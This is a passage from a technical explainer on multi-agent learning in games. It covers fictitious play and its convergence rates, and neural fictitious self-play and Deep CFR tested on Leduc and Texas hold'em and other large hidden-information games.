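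Makkar and colleagues also prove that a summary can contain everything relevant to the current round and still not determine the value of an action. Suppose agents go left or right in the first round, and in the second round those on the left earn a reward equal to the share of the population on the left. Other agents have no effect on the first round, so its summary can be empty, but going left is worth 1 if everyone else goes left and 0 if nobody else does. Their full algorithm handles this by considering the whole sequence of future summaries, but it takes too much computation to run. The routing game lasts only one round, so the problem does not arise there.

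### Estimating the population from nearby agents

In practice, an agent may be unable to observe the whole population or even a random sample of it. Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, let agents estimate how the population is distributed from what they can see. Each agent counts the agents in every visible place, exchanges counts with its neighbours for a few rounds, and assumes that the remaining agents are spread evenly over the places still without a count.

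For example, if 100 agents are on a 10 by 10 grid and one of them has counted 20 agents in nine squares, it assigns the other 80 evenly to the remaining 91 squares, or about 0.9 to each. To do this, it must know the total number of agents. If the 80 are all in one corner, the estimate will be poor until the agent receives a message from another agent that can see that corner.

Whether an agent needs information about the whole population depends on the game. If agents interact only with their neighbours on a network, the population average misses local patterns. However, *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* found that this error was generally smaller when agents had more neighbours.

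Benjamin and Abate's agents also share policies. Each agent estimates how well its policy performs, and its neighbours tend to adopt the better ones. In two games on a 100 by 100 grid, agents earned more by gathering, either anywhere or at one of several targets. The communicating agents earned clearly higher returns than independent learners and a population with a central learner. However, the central learner copied one arbitrary agent's update to everyone, so one that picked the best update might have done as well. Policies in these two games depended only on an agent's own position, so the gains came from sharing policies. Benjamin and Abate tested the population estimates in separate experiments.

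The independent learners had hardly learned anything, yet their exploitability was similar to or slightly lower than that of the communicating agents. When no agents have gathered, a single agent gains little by moving to any particular place, as with random play in the Gaussian Squeeze.

### Cost as the population grows

The table compares the summaries for a game with five actions and 100 places.

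| Summary | Numbers each agent's network receives | Work needed to form it |
|---|---|---|
| One mean action | 5 | One count of the neighbours |
| A mean action for each of four types | 20 | One count per type |
| Attention-weighted mean action | 5 | A score for every neighbour, separately for each agent |
| Dirichlet estimate | 5 | A count of visible neighbours and 100 samples |
| Population distribution | 100 | One count for the whole population |
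| Learned features | as many as the designer chooses | Converting K sampled agents into features |
| Merged local counts | 100 | Messages of 100 numbers in each round |

In every row, the network's input stays the same size as the population grows. Attention scales worst, because if everyone is a neighbour, it needs about a million scores per step for 1,000 agents and 100 million for 10,000. Capping the number of neighbours fixes this. Using types scales well only while there are few of them. Benjamin and Abate's messages stay the same length if agents can count everyone in a visible place. Otherwise, the messages must list individual agents to avoid counting anyone twice, so they grow with the population.

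## Leduc poker: how neural fictitious self-play works

In Battle, a soldier can't see most of the map, but MF-Q still lets it see what its neighbours did. In two-player poker, a player sees every bet the opponent makes, and the difficulty is not knowing the opponent's cards. Heinrich and Silver first tested NFSP on Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

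Leduc hold'em uses six cards: two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player receives one private card and bets, then a shared card appears and the players bet again, with at most two raises per round. A player who pairs the shared card wins; otherwise the higher card wins. The game has 936 information states according to *StratFormer* (2026), a paper on adapting to opponents, which is 468 per player.

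NFSP approximates fictitious play, a procedure George Brown published in 1951, so it helps to see how fictitious play works in a much smaller game.

### Fictitious play in matching pennies

In each round of fictitious play, a player counts the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to their average.

In matching pennies, both players show a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time. *Learning in Repeated Games*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, works through seven rounds, starting the players with made-up counts that rule out ties.

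| Round | Player 1 shows | Player 2 shows | Player 1's count of player 2's (heads, tails) | Player 2's count of player 1's (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (1.5, 2) | (2, 1.5) |
| 1 | tails | tails | (1.5, 3) | (2, 2.5) |
| 2 | tails | heads | (2.5, 3) | (2, 3.5) |
| 3 | tails | heads | (3.5, 3) | (2, 4.5) |
| 4 | heads | heads | (4.5, 3) | (3, 4.5) |
| 5 | heads | heads | (5.5, 3) | (4, 4.5) |
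| 6 | heads | heads | (6.5, 3) | (5, 4.5) |
| 7 | heads | tails | (6.5, 4) | (6, 4.5) |

Player 1 wants the coins to match. Its count starts with more tails than heads, so it shows tails. After round 3 the count has more heads, and player 1 switches to heads. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so it switches to tails after round 6, when its count of player 1's choices has more heads than tails.

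If the players carry on, player 1 shows tails 3 times in a row, then heads 7 times, tails 11 times and heads 15 times, with each run four rounds longer than the last. It still shows one side with certainty in every round, so an opponent who knew its current policy would always win. Its average policy does move closer to an even split, with heads at 70 percent after 10 rounds, 61 percent after 36 and 58 percent after 78, so the useful output of fictitious play is each player's average policy. By the halved definition that Rudolph and colleagues use, the exploitability of the two averages is 0.2 after 10 rounds, 0.11 after 36 and 0.077 after 78. It falls by a factor of 2.6 over nearly eight times as many rounds, so it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

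### Where it converges

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, however the players break ties. In other games the averages don't always converge, but if they do, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Lloyd Shapley found a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which they never converge. He argued that fictitious play can fail only in games that involve both coordination and competition.

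*On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein, 2013) lists other two-player games in which fictitious play converges. These include games where both players always receive the same payoff, and games where repeatedly discarding actions that are always worse than some other action leaves a single outcome. Fictitious play also converges when one player has only two actions, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences. Without that condition, it can fail to converge even when both players have only two actions, if they break ties badly.

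Learning in a zero-sum game can converge even while the averages keep moving. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, considers games with a range of equilibria. In one of them, player 1 chooses a row and receives the number shown.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1/4 by choosing column 3, and player 1 can guarantee 1/4 by playing row 1 anywhere from a quarter to three quarters of the time. Moon proves that in games of this kind, if play starts with no prior beliefs, player 1's average keeps drifting around this range forever, whatever the tie-breaking rule. This does little harm in practice, because exploitability still goes to zero.

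### How slow it can be

Robinson's proof implies that exploitability after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of actions available to the two players. This bound is t^(−1/2) for matching pennies, which is the rate in the example, but only t^(−1/18) if both players have ten actions. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate was t^(−1/2) for all zero-sum games. Researchers disproved this in stages, starting 55 years later.

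*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) shows that exploitability can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) in a game where each player names a number from 1 to n and player 1 wins 1 if the numbers match. This result requires the players to break ties in whatever way slows learning most, and many people suspected that tie-breaking alone caused the slow convergence. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) supported that suspicion by showing that the same game converges at the rate Karlin conjectured when the players break ties in a fixed order.

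Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, settled the question with a ten-action game in which fictitious play converges at only t^(−1/3), even though no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they built a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which fictitious play converges at t^(−1/k). They developed the games with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

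| Game | Ties | Exploitability shrinks like | Extra rounds needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | none in the example | t^(−1/2) | 100 times as many |
| Wang, 10 actions | only in round 1 | t^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Daskalakis and Pan, 4 actions | players break them in the worst way | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
| Abernethy and colleagues, 20 actions | only in round 1 | t^(−1/4) | 10,000 times |
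| Abernethy and colleagues, 76 actions | only in round 1 | t^(−1/8) | 100 million times |

Rock-paper-scissors shows where the delay comes from. If both players start with rock, they cycle through the three actions in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Each action has a running score, the total it would have earned against the opponent's past play. In a game like this, exploitability is the highest score divided by t. The highest score can rise only when the players switch actions, and because the runs keep getting longer, there are only about √t switches in t rounds. Exploitability therefore falls like 1/√t, which is Karlin's rate. Wang joined three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others. The players keep returning to an earlier stage of the cycle, where runs are short and switches frequent, so the highest score grows faster, like t^(2/3). Abernethy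 and colleagues found a way to repeat this reset any number of times by adding a few actions that serve only to reset the cycle.

This probably shouldn't much worry someone who wants to learn poker. The payoffs in these games are carefully tuned, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations of games with random payoffs suggested Karlin's rate. But nobody has a general description of the games in which that rate holds, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular poker game.

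Slow convergence to the equilibrium actions can also be harmless. Brandt and colleagues describe a game with three actions, A, B and C. B beats A and wins 1, while C beats both but wins only a tiny amount ε. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C. If they start with A, B's total payoff against the opponent's past actions stays at 1, while C's grows by ε per round. With ε at about one millionth, the players choose B for about a million rounds before trying C. But exploitability after t of these rounds is only 1/t, so they have almost nothing left to gain by the time they switch.

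Fictitious play can be made faster. If the players could adjust their averages continuously instead of in steps, exploitability would shrink like 1/t. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) matches that rate, up to a constant that depends on the game, by changing how much weight each new best response gets. Ordinary fictitious play gives the best response in round t a weight of 1/t, while this method picks the weight that makes the new averages least exploitable, subject to a small minimum. Without the minimum, the method can get stuck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it moves from all rock to one third rock and two thirds paper, where paper and scissors are equally good responses. If it then picks paper again, no positive weight reduces exploitability, and it stops. Choosing the weight requires computing the exact exploitability of the candidate averages, which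 is easy for a small payoff table but impractical for a large poker game.

### Averaging in a game with several moves

In matching pennies, each player moves once, so a player's average policy is how often it has taken each action. In poker, a player's earlier choices affect which situations it reaches, so the average has to take those choices into account.

Suppose a player has used two policies equally often. Policy A reaches a certain situation with probability 0.9 and then raises. Policy B reaches it with probability 0.1 and then folds. The average policy should behave like a player who tosses a coin before each game to choose between A and B. In 100 games, this player on average uses each policy 50 times, reaching the situation 45 times with A and 5 times with B. So the player raises in 45 of the 50 games that get there, or 90 percent.

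Averaging the two policies separately at each information state would produce a player who gives up 50 percent of the time in a spot where the real player gave up 10 percent of the time. An opponent who trained against this average would be preparing for a strategy the real player did not use.

The general formula for combining two policies, with weights λ₁ and λ₂, is

average(a | s) = [ λ₁ x₁(s) π₁(a | s) + λ₂ x₂(s) π₂(a | s) ] / [ λ₁ x₁(s) + λ₂ x₂(s) ]

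Here x₁(s) is the reach probability, the product of the probabilities that the first policy gives to the player's own actions on the way to s. It leaves out the probabilities of the opponent's actions and the deal of the cards, which are the same whichever policy the player uses. The formula assumes that players remember everything they have seen and done.

A best response can always be deterministic, in which case its reach probability at any information state is either 0 or 1. The average policy at a state then includes only the past best responses whose actions lead to that state. If 3 out of 100 past best responses open with a raise, the average policy after an opening raise is the average of those 3.

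### XFP, the tabular version

Another way to handle games with several moves is to turn the whole game into one large payoff table, in which each row is a complete plan that gives an action for every information state. Leduc hold'em has 468 information states per player and at least two actions in each, so the table would have more than 10¹⁴⁰ rows.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, avoid the table with full-width extensive-form fictitious play, or XFP. It stores one probability per action in each information state and repeats two operations. First it computes a best response to the current average policies by working backwards from the end of the game through every possible state. Then it mixes the best response β into the average policy π at each information state:

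π(s) ← π(s) + [ α x_β(s) / ( (1 − α) x_π(s) + α x_β(s) ) ] · ( β(s) − π(s) )

where α is the weight of the new best response, 1/t in ordinary fictitious play. If π is policy A from the example, β is policy B and α is ½, the fraction is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The player moves a tenth of the way from raising to folding, as it should. The result behaves exactly like fictitious play on the enormous payoff table, so Robinson's guarantee carries over, but the work per pass grows only in proportion to the number of states.

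Heinrich and colleagues tested whether correct averaging matters by comparing XFP in Leduc hold'em with a version that gives the new best response the same weight in every information state. They ran each version five times, with 400,000 passes per run. XFP reliably came much closer to equilibrium, and the other version's exploitability was noisy throughout.

Wrong averaging might also explain an odd result in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which compares methods on Kuhn poker, an even smaller game with three cards. Fictitious play stalled at an exploitability of 0.33, while counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the main tabular alternative, reached an exploitability below 0.01 within 930 passes. CFR raises the probability of actions that would have done better in the past, and the survey attributes its better result to weighting by reach probabilities. Correct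 fictitious play converges in two-player zero-sum games, so the experiment probably used a version without the reach weights.

### Sampling instead of visiting every state

A drawback of XFP is that each full pass does the same work on every state, including hands that almost never come up. To avoid this, Heinrich and colleagues introduced a second method, fictitious self-play (FSP), which learns from sampled games. Each player uses Q-learning on recorded games to find an approximate best response, and counts its own recorded actions to estimate its average policy.

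This is legitimate because fictitious play still converges with approximate best responses, provided that the errors shrink to zero over time. The errors also don't pile up much from one round to the next. If a policy is within ε of the best response to the opponent's current average, and the opponent then mixes in a new policy with weight α, the old policy is still within

ε + α (R − ε)

of the best response, where R is the range of possible payoffs. With R = 10, ε = 0.1 and α = 1/1,000, this is about 0.11. The learner only has to make up the difference. Whether a fixed amount of learning per round is always enough was an open question when they wrote.

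Both methods ran for 300 seconds per game. In ordinary Leduc hold'em, XFP clearly outperformed FSP. In a version with 60 cards, XFP learned more slowly than FSP because it has to consider every pair of hands, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of cards. FSP only considers what one player can see, which grows in proportion to the number of cards.

The difference was larger in a game that reproduces the last betting round of Limit Texas hold'em, with about 10 million states but only around 4,000 information states. An expert poker player estimated which cards each player would be likely to hold at that point. FSP reached an exploitability of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while XFP was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds. (These figures add the two players' best-response payoffs, so they are twice what the halved definition would give.) When Heinrich and colleagues replaced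 the expert's estimates with equal probabilities for all hands, FSP did considerably worse and XFP did about the same. FSP's sampling concentrates on likely hands, so it benefits when some hands are much likelier than others.

### NFSP step by step

FSP still stored its policies in tables. NFSP replaces the tables with two neural networks per agent. The best-response network estimates the Q-value of each action in each information state. To play its best response, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, with some random exploration. The average-policy network takes the same information state and outputs a probability for each action.

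Training in Leduc hold'em goes as follows:

1. Before each hand, each agent chooses a policy for the entire hand. With probability 0.1 it uses its best response, and otherwise its average policy.
2. During the hand, it stores every step (information state, action, reward and next information state) in a memory for reinforcement learning, which holds 200,000 steps.
3. If it is using its best response, it also stores the information state and action in a second memory, which holds 2 million entries.
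4. For every 128 steps of play, it updates each network twice, using 128 random samples from that network's memory each time.

The best-response network is trained by ordinary deep Q-learning, with targets from a slower-changing copy of the network, as in MF-Q. The average-policy network learns by imitation. Its updates reduce −log Π(a | s), where Π is the network's output and a is the action the agent took in state s while playing its best response. This trains the network to give each action a probability proportional to how often it appears in the memory for that state.

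The memory automatically weights each policy by its reach probability, so the agent doesn't have to compute it. Suppose the agent plays policy A for 50 hands and policy B for 50 hands. If A reaches the situation 45 times and raises, and B reaches it 5 times and folds, the memory receives 45 raises and 5 folds. A network trained to imitate these entries will raise 90 percent of the time. The agent has to play one policy for the entire hand, because switching partway through would fill the memory with entries from A and B in the wrong proportions.

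### Two memories that forget differently

The memory for the best response is circular, so each new step overwrites the oldest one. This suits the best response because it should beat the opponent's current average play, and old hands show how the opponent used to play.

The memory for the average policy must instead represent the agent's entire history equally. It can't keep everything, so Heinrich and Silver use reservoir sampling. The memory first fills with M entries. After that, the n-th entry to arrive gets in with probability M/n and replaces an existing entry chosen at random. If the capacity is 2 million, the ten-millionth entry has a 20 percent chance of getting in.

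The entries that are already there end up with the same chance as the newcomer. Before the n-th arrival, each past entry is in the memory with probability M/(n − 1). The newcomer pushes out any particular one with probability M/n × 1/M = 1/n. The chance that an entry was there and survives is

M/(n − 1) × (1 − 1/n) = M/n

so the first best response the agent ever played and its latest one are equally likely to be among the samples. New behaviour then makes up an ever smaller part of the memory, just as it does in fictitious play, where the t-th best response has weight 1/t.

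### The anticipatory parameter

The probability of 0.1 in step 1 is the anticipatory parameter, η. Each agent has to play its best response some of the time because its average-policy network learns by imitating that play. An agent's best response should beat its opponent's average policy, so the simplest scheme would have both agents always play their average policies and learn best responses on the side, but this would leave the network with nothing to imitate.

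With η at 0.1, each agent faces an opponent that plays

(1 − η) × average + η × best response = average + η × (best response − average)

The last bracket is the direction in which the opponent's average strategy is about to move, so the agent in effect responds to a short-term forecast. Suppose player 1 in matching pennies has shown heads 60 percent of the time so far and now prefers tails. With η = 0.1, player 2 would face heads 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the time. Earlier work on a continuous version of fictitious play had shown that such a forecast can make learning more stable if η suits the game.

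If η were 0.5, player 2 would face heads only 30 percent of the time, so its best response would switch from tails to heads even though player 1's average strategy still played heads well over half the time. A large η therefore makes agents react mainly to each other's latest moves, which is how independent learners end up cycling through strategies.

### Results in Leduc hold'em

The networks receive an information state as 30 numbers, 6 for the cards and 24 for the betting so far. Heinrich and Silver tuned their settings by hand for networks with one hidden layer of 64 units, then repeated the experiment with other sizes using the same settings, and larger networks did better. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, measured as the average of the two players' best-response payoffs. If only one player could improve, that player could therefore gain up to 0.12 per hand. Under the standard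 rules, each player puts in 1 before the cards are dealt.

They then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A sliding window of recent entries instead of the reservoir | exploitability diverged |
| η = 0.5 instead of 0.1 | learning levelled off |
| A reservoir that favours recent entries | noisy performance |

The sliding window did the most harm. Theory predicts some harm, because an agent that averages only its recent best responses never takes smaller steps, so its average keeps swinging. Heinrich and Silver suspect that an η of 0.5 violates the stability conditions of the continuous version of fictitious play.

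Heinrich and Silver also tested a deep Q-network (DQN) in the same game, because its agents also learn from past play and so might respond to each other's history. For a fair comparison, they tried 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type and kept the best one. DQN's greedy policy was highly exploitable, as expected for a deterministic policy in poker. They then tested whether its average behaviour would approach an equilibrium, as in fictitious play. They set η to 1, so that the agents always played their best responses, and trained a separate network to estimate the average policy without influencing play. The average policy did not approach an equilibrium either.

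So an average-policy network is not enough if the agents don't play the average policy. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the DQN agents' experience, which covers few situations and changes abruptly whenever a greedy choice flips. NFSP agents mostly play an average that changes more and more slowly, so their networks learn from steadier data.

### How much error fictitious play tolerates

NFSP has errors in both its best responses and its averages. To see how much each kind matters, Heinrich and Silver deliberately added errors to XFP.

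In one test, a constant replaced the shrinking weight of 1/t, which is roughly what happens when a memory favours recent entries. Learning levelled off instead of diverging. Smaller constants gave better final results but slower progress at the start. With a weight of 1, each player responds only to the other's latest policy, and learning did not converge in Leduc hold'em. These results make it more surprising that learning diverged with the sliding window, which also forgets old play. One likely reason is that a table keeps its old probabilities for a situation that hasn't come up lately, while a network can lose them as it trains on other situations.

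In the other test, they added noise to the best responses. At each step of the backward calculation, XFP passed back the value of a random action with probability ε, and otherwise the value of the best action. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried.

This is encouraging, but neural network errors are a harder problem than random noise. Random errors differ from pass to pass, so they partly cancel in the average, whereas a network's error on one hand is likely to recur on the next pass and to affect similar hands.

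### What the comparison with XFP shows

XFP typically reaches an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc hold'em after about 1,000 passes. One pass covers 3,780 decision points, counting every deal separately, so 1,000 passes make fewer than 4 million visits. The same research group had earlier run XFP for 400,000 passes, so 1,000 is very early in a tabular run. *StratFormer* ran tabular CFR for a million passes and brought exploitability below 0.000001, also averaged over the two players.

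NFSP is far less precise than a tabular method in this game, and it doesn't save storage. A network with 30 inputs, 64 hidden units and 3 outputs has about 2,200 weights, while a table for one player needs at most 468 × 3 = 1,404 entries. The Leduc results show that training two networks by fictitious play can get close to an equilibrium, which was new for deep reinforcement learning, but not that the networks can generalise across situations too numerous to store.

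NFSP is less precise, but it never makes a full pass through the game. An agent learns from the hands it plays and needs neither a list of the game's states nor a copy of the rules. This helps little with Leduc hold'em's 3,780 decision points, but a great deal in games with too many to visit, such as Limit Texas hold'em, which Heinrich and Silver tried next. The FSP experiments showed a similar pattern, with sampling doing worse than the full pass in ordinary Leduc hold'em but overtaking it with 60 cards.

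Later researchers have improved NFSP's components, but the results still fall short of optimal play. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast game simulators, replaces the Q-learning in NFSP with either PPO or PQN, two newer reinforcement learning methods. Both versions did better than plain PPO and PQN in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em, but neither was close to optimal in Leduc. Deep CFR, a neural version of CFR, also struggled with Leduc, although it nearly solved Kuhn poker. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) reports that NFSP performed poorly in standard games with hidden information and therefore leaves it out of a test on a larger poker game.

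## Limit Texas hold'em and five other large two-player games

In Leduc hold'em, each of NFSP's networks had more weights than a table for one player would have had entries. Heinrich and Silver's second test was two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has more than 10¹⁴ information states according to *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Brown, Lerer and colleagues, 2019). Its networks for this game had about 1.9 million weights each, so NFSP had to play sensibly in situations that never came up in training.

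*Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) describes limit Texas hold'em as a game with four betting rounds, in which one player starts by posting $50 and the other $100. Raises are $100 in the first two rounds and $200 in the last two, and the rules cap the number of raises. Three shared cards appear after the first round, and one more after each of the next two. Poker researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind (the $100 bet) per hand, abbreviated mbb.

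### NFSP against three poker programs

Heinrich and Silver described each information state with 288 numbers, 208 for the cards and 80 for the betting, and gave the networks no hints about which hands are strong. The memory for the average policy held 30 million entries and admitted each new one with a probability of at least 25 percent, so it would begin to favour recent play after 120 million entries had arrived. A memory of this kind had made learning noisy in Leduc. The researchers tried nine configurations, kept the best, and played it against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

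| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

A player who always folds loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because it alternates between giving up half a big blind and a whole one. On the same scale, expert humans typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games, and the better half of the competition's programs won up to 50 against one another. Heinrich and Silver concluded that NFSP was competitive with superhuman programs. That conclusion is fair for NFSP's two smaller losses but generous for the largest, which is about as much as an expert wins against ordinary online opponents.

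The figures also come from a modified policy, which always took the action to which the average-policy network gave the highest probability. In tests against SmooCT during training, this version lost about 20 per hand, while the average policy itself lost about 50. Always taking the most likely action probably helps by removing the network's occasional bad choices, and a fixed opponent can't learn to exploit the predictability. But the modified policy is deterministic, and fictitious play gives no reason to expect a deterministic version of the average to be near equilibrium.

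Heinrich and Silver did not measure exploitability in limit hold'em, so their result shows only how NFSP fared against three programs. NFSP was also not the strongest method available, since Bowling and colleagues had essentially solved the game in 2015 with a tabular form of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). NFSP's achievement was to get close to the leading programs without their hand-designed abstractions, which group similar poker hands and treat them as one.

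### Learning from regret

Three years later, Brown and colleagues outperformed NFSP with Deep CFR, a neural version of CFR. An action's regret is what it would have earned minus what the player's policy earned, summed over all rounds so far. Under regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret and ignores actions with negative regret.

Suppose a player in rock-paper-scissors starts with an even mix and the opponent plays rock. The mix earns 0 on average, while rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1. The regret for each move is what it would have earned minus what the player earned, so the regrets are also 0, 1 and −1. Only paper's is positive, so the player switches to paper. If the opponent now plays scissors, the player earns −1, where rock would have earned 1 and scissors 0. The total regrets become 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for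 scissors, and the player next chooses rock two thirds of the time and paper one third. Fictitious play would always choose rock, the best response to an opponent who has played rock once and scissors once.

CFR applies this rule separately at each information state. It weights each regret by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that state if the player tried to reach it. As in fictitious play, the average of all the policies approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. But CFR has a better guarantee. Its exploitability shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, the rate Karlin wrongly conjectured for fictitious play, and usually faster in practice.

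Deep CFR replaces the table of regrets with a network. In each iteration, the program plays through parts of the game thousands of times for each player. It tries every action at that player's decisions, but samples one action at each opponent decision and one outcome for each deal. It stores the resulting regrets in a reservoir like NFSP's, then trains a new network from scratch to predict them. At the end, it trains a second network to predict the average policy.

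To try every action, the program must return to the same position several times, which is possible in a simulator but not against a real opponent. NFSP only has to play hands from start to finish, so the two methods learn from different information.

### Deep CFR against NFSP

Brown and colleagues compared the two methods in limit hold'em and in flop hold'em, which ends after the second round of betting and has more than a billion information states. Flop hold'em is small enough that they could calculate exploitability. In limit hold'em, they tested the methods' policies against each other and against three tabular CFR policies, each computed for an abstraction of a different size.

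| Test (mbb per hand) | Deep CFR | NFSP |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability in flop hold'em | 37 | 47 |
| Limit hold'em, against each other | +43 | −43 |
| Against an abstraction with 3.3 million groups | +6 | −40 |
| Against an abstraction with 33 million groups | −6 | −49 |
| Against an abstraction with 330 million groups | −11 | −55 |

Exploitability here is the sum of the two players' figures. Averaging them instead would give 18.5 for Deep CFR and 23.5 for NFSP. On the table's scale, two players who always fold would score 1,500. NFSP therefore did far better than always folding in a game with a billion information states, and only moderately worse than Deep CFR.

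The gap looks larger in the direct matches. In 2007, human professionals lost by about 52 per hand to a program whose abstraction had roughly 300 million groups, and NFSP lost by 55 per hand to one of similar size. The comparison is rough because the two opponents were different programs, but it suggests that NFSP is closer to a strong human than to a superhuman program.

Brown and colleagues seem to have tested NFSP fairly. They gave it the same network design as Deep CFR and reported its best result from a range of settings. Their version also reached 0.037 in Leduc hold'em, which they describe as substantially lower than Heinrich and Silver's result.

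Deep CFR needed a reservoir as much as NFSP did. With a sliding window of recent entries, its exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. Continuing to train the old network in each iteration, instead of training a new one from scratch, left the final exploitability about 50 percent higher.

CFR is harder to use when the program can't return to a position. If it follows one sampled line of play, it must divide each payoff by the probability of that line, which makes the estimates very noisy. For example, a payoff from a line with a probability of one in a thousand is multiplied by a thousand. In *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, four neural versions of CFR played flop hold'em against five rule-based programs. The two older versions lost 7.8 and 2.0 chips on average, although the smaller loss was within the margin of error. The two newer ones won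 between 11 and 12 chips.

### Five games large enough to test generalisation

By 2025 most comparisons of NFSP with competing algorithms still used either tiny games or matches between programs. Rudolph and colleagues argue that neither is a good test. In Leduc hold'em, a program succeeds by learning precise probabilities for a few hundred recurring situations, but in a large game it must play reasonably in situations it has never seen. Matches can mislead because A may beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

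They therefore chose five games with millions of information states and wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in each, mostly in 30 to 90 seconds. The software stores each game in a form about a thousand times more compact than a full tree of possible moves.

| Game | Information states | Player 1's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
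| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In liar's dice, each player privately rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making higher and higher bids about all four dice, such as "two dice showing four", until one calls the other a liar. In hex, one player tries to connect the top and bottom of a 3 by 3 board, and the other tries to connect the left and right. "Dark" and "phantom" mean that players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied square normally chooses again, but loses the turn in the "abrupt" versions.

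Dark hex is an odd test of bluffing because player 1 has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so player 2's policy doesn't affect exploitability. The other four games have no such strategy.

### Seven methods and 7,000 runs

Rudolph and colleagues compared NFSP with six other methods.

| Method | How it learns |
|---|---|
| NFSP | Best responses to the opponent's average past play |
| PSRO | Best responses to an equilibrium among earlier best responses |
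| ESCHER | A neural version of CFR that avoids dividing by small probabilities |
| R-NaD | Self-play with a reward penalty for straying from a reference policy |
| PPO, PPG and MMD | Policy gradients in self-play |

For each method and game, the study trained 50 random settings three times each, for a total of 5,250 runs. It then trained the five best settings for each pair ten more times from new random starting points, which added 1,750 runs. These repeats matter because the best of 50 settings may just have been lucky. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used networks with three layers of 512 units.

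PPO and PPG are general-purpose methods that researchers developed for single-agent problems. They raise the probability of actions that did better than expected, limit how far the policy can move in one update, and pay a bonus for keeping the policy random. MMD, or magnetic mirror descent, has the same three ingredients in a more explicit form. Its next policy is the π that maximises

(average value of π's actions) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, current policy)

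where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, ρ is a reference policy, and α and η set the strength of the two penalties. With an even mix as the reference, the first penalty works like PPO's bonus for randomness. The second keeps each step small.

Matching pennies shows why the pull towards a reference helps. With ordinary policy gradients, player 1 drifts towards whichever side player 2 shows more often, player 2 drifts away from it, and the two circle the even split without reaching it. A pull towards the even split makes each circle smaller if the steps are small enough. The current policy then approaches a fixed point, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute an average.

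### Results

All three policy-gradient methods did similarly well. NFSP approached or matched them in a few cases but was usually worse, as was R-NaD. PSRO found an exact equilibrium in dark hex on some runs, but its median setting had an exploitability of at least 0.98 in all four board games, where 1 is the worst possible. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. Matches between the best policies gave a similar ranking, with NFSP among the clear losers. Rudolph and colleagues give the match results as numbers but NFSP's exploitability only in charts.

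The winners were not close to equilibrium either. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their MMD code against earlier work, it reached an exploitability of about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and about 0.20 in abrupt dark hex after 10 million steps. A tabular method does far better in the same games if it can visit every state.

### Why averaging is expensive

Part of NFSP's difficulty comes from fictitious play rather than the neural networks. Rudolph and colleagues also ran tabular methods for 512 iterations each, using exact calculations.

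| Game | Fictitious play | CFR | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 0.193 | 0.030 | 0.0010 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.287 | 0.016 | 0.0004 |

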